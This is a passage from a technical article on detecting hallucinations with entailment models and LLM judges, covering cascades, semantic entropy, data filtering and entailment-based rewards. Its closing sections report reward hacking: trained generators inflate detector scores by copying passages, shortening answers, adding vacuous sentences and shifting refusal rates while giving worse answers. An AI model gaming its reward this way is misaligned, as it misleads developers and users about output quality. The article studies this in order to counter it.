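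A local model also gives repeatable results. Its weights stay the same until the operator replaces them, so a change in the flag rate must come from the text or the settings. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that they may not be able to repeat their own test exactly, because providers can change or withdraw the models it uses. Anyone who uses a hosted judge to track a hallucination rate over several months has the same problem.

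Speed matters when a user is waiting. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the decision models took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds per response and gpt-6-sol took 1.6 to 2.6 seconds, depending on the type of hallucination. A detector running locally also avoids network delay.

### The case for a large model

Long sources favor a model that can read everything at once. The two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested scored about 80% on sources under 200 words but only 74% or 75% on sources of 800 words or more. There are no scores by source length for the frontier model, but it scored 75.0% on a sample of claims about CNN/Daily Mail articles, while the decision models scored 67.1% and 65.8% on the full set. *MiniCheck* notes that LLM-AggreFact doesn't test evidence spread over several documents, so these benchmarks may understate the advantage of large models.

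Arithmetic and multi-step inference are harder still, because the source doesn't state the answer. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that Jev came within three points of GPT-6, at 0.36% of the fee, when it could find the verdict directly in the text. It fell behind on mathematics, code and logic.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small decision model called Kev-4B was 63.3% accurate on JudgeBench, a general test of judging answers, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning was 93.4% accurate. Kev-4B reached 88.0% when given a reference answer to compare with, but the price per 1,000 items rose from $0.09 to $4.47, presumably because a larger model had to write the reference. Small models seem to be much better at comparing two texts than at working out an answer. In hallucination detection, the source is the reference, so a small model should cope if the source states the claim.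 If a report lists quarterly sales and the claim gives the annual total, the quarterly figures have to be added up before the model can compare them with the claim.

A large model can also explain its verdict, which a RoBERTa classifier can't. At gpt-6-sol's price, a 200-token explanation adds about $2 per 1,000 responses. Smaller generative models can learn to explain their verdicts too. *FaithLens* (2025) trains one with eight billion parameters, and *InFi-Check* (2026) describes a detector that also names the type of error, cites evidence and proposes a correction. A reviewer still has to check the explanation, since a model may give a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict.

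### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cascade combines the two approaches:

1. The small model scores every claim.
2. Claims with a very high score pass, and claims with a very low score are flagged.
3. The stronger model decides the rest.

If every response goes through the small model at a cost of $c_s$ and a share $r$ also goes to the large one at a cost of $c_l$, the average cost per response is $c_s + r c_l$. Running Perplexity Decider first on 1,000 responses and having gpt-6-sol judge 20% of them would cost about $0.85, compared with $4.10 if gpt-6-sol judged them all.

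Li and colleagues tested this design with Jev and GPT-6 on 1,610 pairs from general judging tasks, using a threshold they fixed in advance. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

The evidence for hallucination detection is more modest. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* does not establish that sending the least confident claims to the large model works better than sending the same number at random, though with 495 claims it could easily have missed a real difference. Hobbs and Hinson skipped their frontier model only when both decision models confidently classified a claim as supported. Those verdicts were 98.7% correct but covered only 20% of the claims, so the other 80% still went to the frontier model.

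The second model doesn't have to be large. Liu and colleagues sent Jev the 20% of RAGTruth responses that Perplexity Decider was least confident about. This raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, at about 1.3% of gpt-6-sol's cost. Choosing the percentage to send on separate data gave 84.2%, which was no longer clearly better than gpt-6-sol. Sending many more responses to Jev lowered accuracy, and on logical contradictions the best cascade sent it none.

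A cascade can't correct the small model's confident mistakes, because they never reach the second stage. BERT gave the false sentence about the Fraser house an entailment score of 96%, so a cascade built on it would probably have passed the sentence without further checks. The remedy is to also send a random sample of confident passes to the stronger judge or a person, and to lower the share that passes automatically if too many are wrong.

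A stronger judge may repeat the small detector's mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which studied grading against a rubric, large models repeated at least 96% of a sample of Jev's confident errors, though some of these could be labeling errors. The errors overlapped much less on RAGTruth, where Perplexity Decider and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 4% of the responses, so a second opinion is more useful there.

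### Where to start

No ranking of detectors is safe to adopt without testing it on the system in question. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors on the output of two three-billion-parameter language models and found nearly opposite rankings (a rank correlation of −0.80). The choices below are therefore starting points to try on labelled responses from that system.

| Task | Source length | Volume | Costlier error | First choice |
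|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries or answers that stay close to the source | Up to a few hundred words | High | False alarm | A small detector trained on generation errors, or a decision model |
| The same, written by a frontier model | Up to a few hundred words | High | Miss | A cascade with a strict first stage and random checks of what it passes |
| Reports that combine distant passages or several documents | Thousands of words | Low | Miss | A large model that reads all the evidence, then a human reviewer |
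| Claims that need arithmetic or several steps | Any | Low | Either | A large model with reasoning, and code for the calculations |
| Confidential records | Short | Any | Either | A small detector on the operator's own hardware |
| Confidential records | Long | Low | Miss | A large open model on the operator's own hardware |
| Tracking a hallucination rate over time | Any | Any | Either | A local model with fixed weights, checked against new labels |
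| Showing an editor which words to fix | Short | High | False alarm | A word-level detector |

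## Comparing sampled answers, filtering text and training generators

When a chatbot answers from memory, there is no source to use as the premise. A developer can still test factuality, though not faithfulness to a source, by sampling several answers to the same question and using an NLI model to compare them. The chatbot will probably give the same answer each time if its training data covered the fact well, whereas guesses tend to vary.

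*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tests a response against 20 further samples from the same generator. Each sample in turn is the premise, and each sentence of the response is a hypothesis. The score for sentence $i$ is its average contradiction probability over the $N$ samples, rescaled without the neutral label:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e^{z_C}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_C}}$$

Suppose the response says that a museum opened in 1998. If five samples agree and score 0.05 each, and 15 give other years and score 0.95 each, the average is 0.73, which suggests a hallucination.

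Dropping the neutral label is easier to defend when comparing sampled answers than when checking text against a source. Two biographies of the same person may mention different facts, so a sample that omits a detail is only weak evidence against that detail. Even so, such a sample can count as much as one that clearly supports or contradicts the detail.

The test data were 238 biographies written by GPT-3. The NLI version's scores correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of each biography's accuracy, compared with 0.65 for a version that looks for words rare in the samples and 0.78 for one that prompts GPT-3.5. The NLI version did better with real Wikipedia text as the premise than with the samples, so sampling is best kept for cases where no source is available.

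### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group sampled answers by meaning and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers are in the same group if each entails the other. The entailment model also takes the question as input, because "Paris" means little without "What is the capital of France?"

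If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose six of ten answers say that the museum opened in 1998, three say 1989 and one says 2001:

$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

This entropy is measured in nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give 1.30 bits for the same answers, so a threshold from one paper may not work with another's code. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 nats if all ten differ. This discrete version needs only the text of the answers. The full version weights each answer by its probability under the generator, and the two perform about equally well.

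Requiring entailment in both directions can split answers that a reader would accept as the same. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers fell into two groups, which made the entropy misleadingly high.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, without giving them the passages that contain the answers. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average ROC AUC of 79.0. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 69.1, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 68.7. They chose GPT-3.5 over DeBERTa trained on MNLI for the entailment step because GPT-3.5's classifications agreed well with human raters'. A small NLI model costs less to run, but these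 results don't show how well it would work.

Long responses need an extra step, because two samples of a biography may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

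These models are now old, but semantic entropy also did well on somewhat newer ones in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which compared six detection methods. The paper used GPT-4o mini to grade answers as correct or incorrect. Semantic entropy had the highest average ROC AUC for both Llama 3.1 8B (76.0) and Mistral 7B (71.2), but its lead over very simple methods was small. When the models were given a few example answers first, semantic entropy scored 77.3 for Llama and 73.2 for Mistral, while the average length of the sampled answers scored 72.1 and 71.3. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so answer length is a useful baseline to run alongside semantic entropy.

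Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Ten answers can require 45 comparisons, each in both directions, if every answer has a different meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

### Errors that repeat

Agreement between samples shows only that the generator is consistent. If it picked up a common misconception in training, all ten answers may repeat it. They then form a single group with an entropy of 0, just like a correct answer the generator always gives, so no threshold can separate the two. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their method to "confabulations", errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

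Models repeat the same error across samples often enough to matter. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), when all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time in some datasets.

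The training that turns a language model into a chatbot can make this worse. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) examines direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. DPO made the sampled answers much more alike, although the model kept 66% of its uncertainty about individual tokens. In one test, the samples formed a single group for 79% of the questions. On those questions, methods that compare samples did no better than chance.

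A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that also checking for agreement with another model improved detection, even if that model was weaker. To save money, its two-stage method uses the second model only when the first model's samples agree moderately. It therefore misses errors that the first model repeats in every sample, unless some unanimous answers also go to the second model.

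Li and colleagues instead changed the generator. They fine-tuned three models to phrase correct answers in many ways, hoping that wrong answers would then vary in meaning as well. Their full method raised the average ROC AUC of semantic entropy across three datasets from 71.2 to 76.1. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 73.6, so about half of the gain didn't depend on the varied phrasing. Only people who can retrain the generator can use the method.

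### Selecting and trimming outputs

If there is a source, an NLI model can choose the best-supported of several responses, as in the 2019 reranking experiment. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) extends this to a search through possible answers, steered by an NLI score. For an answer with $L$ sentences, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max_{e}\left(w_E\,p_E + w_N\,p_N + w_C\,p_C\right)$$

where $p_E$, $p_N$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities of the three labels for sentence $l$ given the evidence snippet $e$. The weight on contradiction, $w_C$, is strongly negative, so that the search abandons answers that conflict with the evidence.

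The maximum can cancel that penalty. With weights of 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −5 for contradiction, a snippet that contradicts a sentence with a probability of 0.95 and entails it with a probability of 0.02 scores −4.73. An unrelated snippet, with 0.98 on neutral and 0.01 on each of the other labels, scores −0.04. The formula keeps the higher score, so the contradiction has almost no effect. HallDetect avoids this problem by taking the highest contradiction probability separately.

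Selection also tends to favor short responses. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a response with three claims is fully supported 73% of the time, but one with eight claims is fully supported only 43% of the time. The best-supported candidate will therefore often be the one that covers the least. It may also copy more than the others, because detectors give copied sentences high scores.

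Deleting unsupported sentences from a single response has more predictable drawbacks. Suppose 20 of 100 sentences are unsupported, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the supported ones. Deleting every flagged sentence leaves 76, including four unsupported ones. The error rate falls from 20% to about 5%, but eight supported sentences are lost. Since detectors tend to reject supported claims that reword the source heavily, the remaining text will probably be closer to the source's wording. Someone also has to check that the remaining sentences still make sense without the deleted ones.

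### Filtering training data

A generator trained on unsupported summaries learns to write them, so another option is to remove them from its training data. Roit, Ferret and colleagues tried this on XSum in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023). They used the T5-11B detector from *TRUE* to discard summaries that weren't entailed by their articles, which left 60% of the training set, and trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 summarizer on the rest.

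The detector rated 74.5% of the new model's summaries as entailed, up from 63.9% without filtering. But human raters judged 31.3% of the summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3% without filtering, a difference within the margin of error.

The filter was probably too lenient. Raters found only 23.6% of the BBC's own test summaries supported. If the training summaries are similar, at most about 40% of those that passed the filter were supported, even if it discarded none of the supported ones.

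Filtering had little effect on coverage or copying. The average summary became about one token shorter, and the share of its words that also appear in the article went from 68.9% to 69.2%. Raters found that the summaries captured the main points about as often as before.

### Entailment as a reward

Roit and colleagues got a much larger improvement by using the same detector in reinforcement learning. The summarizer writes a summary, the detector scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. This method requires articles but no reference summaries.

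An entailment score says nothing about whether a summary is useful, so the reward also includes a penalty for drifting from the original summarizer. For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the total reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\ln p(\text{entailment}\mid x,y) - \alpha\sum_n \ln\frac{\pi(y_n)}{\pi_0(y_n)}$$

Here $\pi(y_n)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to token $n$, given the article and the preceding tokens, and $\pi_0(y_n)$ is the original model's probability for the same token. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

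For example, suppose one summary contains an invented detail and has an entailment probability of 0.1, and the model is as likely to write it as the original model was. A second summary leaves the detail out and has an entailment probability of 0.9, but the model is now about 3,000 times as likely to write it as the original was, so the sum in the penalty is 8.

| Summary | Reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Reward, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
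|---|---|---|---|
| With the invented detail | −2.07 | −1.84 | −1.61 |
| Without it | −0.89 | −1.68 | −2.47 |

At 0.1 the faithful summary is clearly better, at 0.2 it is only slightly better, and at 0.3 the penalty outweighs the gain in entailment.

Roit and colleagues trained one version with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and another at 0.2. The second was also trained with more cautious sampling, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference between them. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per system and were told to answer "no" for even a slight flaw.

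| Summaries | Entailed, according to the detector | Supported, according to people | Captures the main points | Concise | Average tokens | Words also in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Reward, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 | 75.0% |
| Reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
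| BBC's own | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – | – |

With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that people found supported doubled, and the summaries captured the main points more often. A higher share of their words came from the article, but copied stretches remained short. Removing invented names and places also raises that share, so the increase need not mean copying.

Many of the improvements came from omitting details or making them less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the detector's classification changed during training. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

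The detector's score rose more than the quality of the summaries did. The detector accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the version with the weaker penalty, whereas people accepted 56.6%. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 contained a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title, and the detector had accepted most of these. Training can't remove errors that the reward model doesn't detect. The score from Q², the question-based method, rose by 14 points, compared with 31 for the detector used in training.

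Later work applies the idea to newer models. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several detectors to build preference pairs. On XSum, this raised the AlignScore of BART, a 2019 model, from 61.9 to 86.6 but lowered its word overlap with the reference summaries from 36.4 to 33.9. A Llama model that already scored 86.1 gained only 2.6 points. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends rewards for answers based on retrieved documents, but warns that not every reward helps every model.

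### Exploiting the reward

A generator can raise its entailment score by writing shorter summaries, without becoming more reliable. Roit and colleagues found that their smallest summarizer, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the references. The versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept their summaries at roughly the original length, which suggests that larger models are less prone to this problem.

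Size doesn't prevent it in general. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the share of sentences that MiniCheck 7B classified as supported as the reward. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

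Copying raises this reward because copied sentences are nearly always supported. In RAGTruth's human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences are unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those a model wrote itself. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that are supported, the expected reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With the RAGTruth figures, increasing the copied share from 40% to 80% raises the reward from 0.92 to 0.96, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

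The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. A vacuous sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of the expected short answers that appear in the response.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Expected answers included |
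|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO nearly maximized the reward with short, mostly copied answers. With the drift penalty that Roit and colleagues used as a safeguard, the model copied as much as it had before training but refused more than twice as often. With a penalty on copying, it refused almost two thirds of the questions. All three versions got a higher reward than the original model but gave worse answers.

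GRPO contributes to the problem because it rewards each answer as a whole. If an answer has a high reward, training makes all of its sentences more likely, including the copied and vacuous ones. GRPO hardly distinguishes between copied sentences and supported sentences that the model wrote itself. Among the sentences whose probability changed, it made 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported ones more likely.

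### Rewarding sentences instead of answers

Pham and colleagues propose a reward for individual sentences, called Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words lie in stretches of five or more words copied from the passages.
- The question alone doesn't support it.
- MiniCheck gives it a probability $p$ above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

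The credit for a sentence that passes is $1 - \ln p / \ln 0.5$, which is 0.26 for a probability of 0.6 and 0.85 for 0.9. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question. Suppose there are only three sentences, and a supported one gets a credit of 0.85 while a copied one and a vacuous one get 0. The mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so the supported sentence gets a weight of +1.4 and each of the others gets −0.7. Training makes the supported sentence more likely and the other two less likely, even if all three come from the same answer.

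Both added tests matter. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words instead of 22%. Without the test for vacuous sentences, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

A model trained against a detector needs to be evaluated by a different judge. Pham and colleagues measured the error rate of self-written sentences with Gemma 4 31B, an LLM that had no part in the training. Across four models and five sets of questions, the rate fell by a median of 38%, while the number of supported self-written sentences per answer rose by 46%. The 46% figure comes from MiniCheck's Flan-T5, which is less independent because it is related to the detector used in training.

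People confirmed the improvement on 250 questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, finding 24.8% of the trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% of the original model's. In a separate comparison of 75 pairs of answers, they preferred the new method in 28 and GRPO with a drift penalty in 14, and the rest were ties. The drift-penalty version had the higher average reward (92.7% against 90.6%), so choosing by reward would have selected the method whose answers people preferred less often.

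The copying test doesn't catch close paraphrases, although the trained models wrote fewer of them than the original models in 17 of the 20 settings. Refusals are a bigger concern because they earn no credit under this method, so the trained models refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer. On such questions, the LLM judge preferred the original model's refusals. Developers who use an entailment reward should therefore include unanswerable questions in the test set and track answer length, copying and refusals along with the detector's score.
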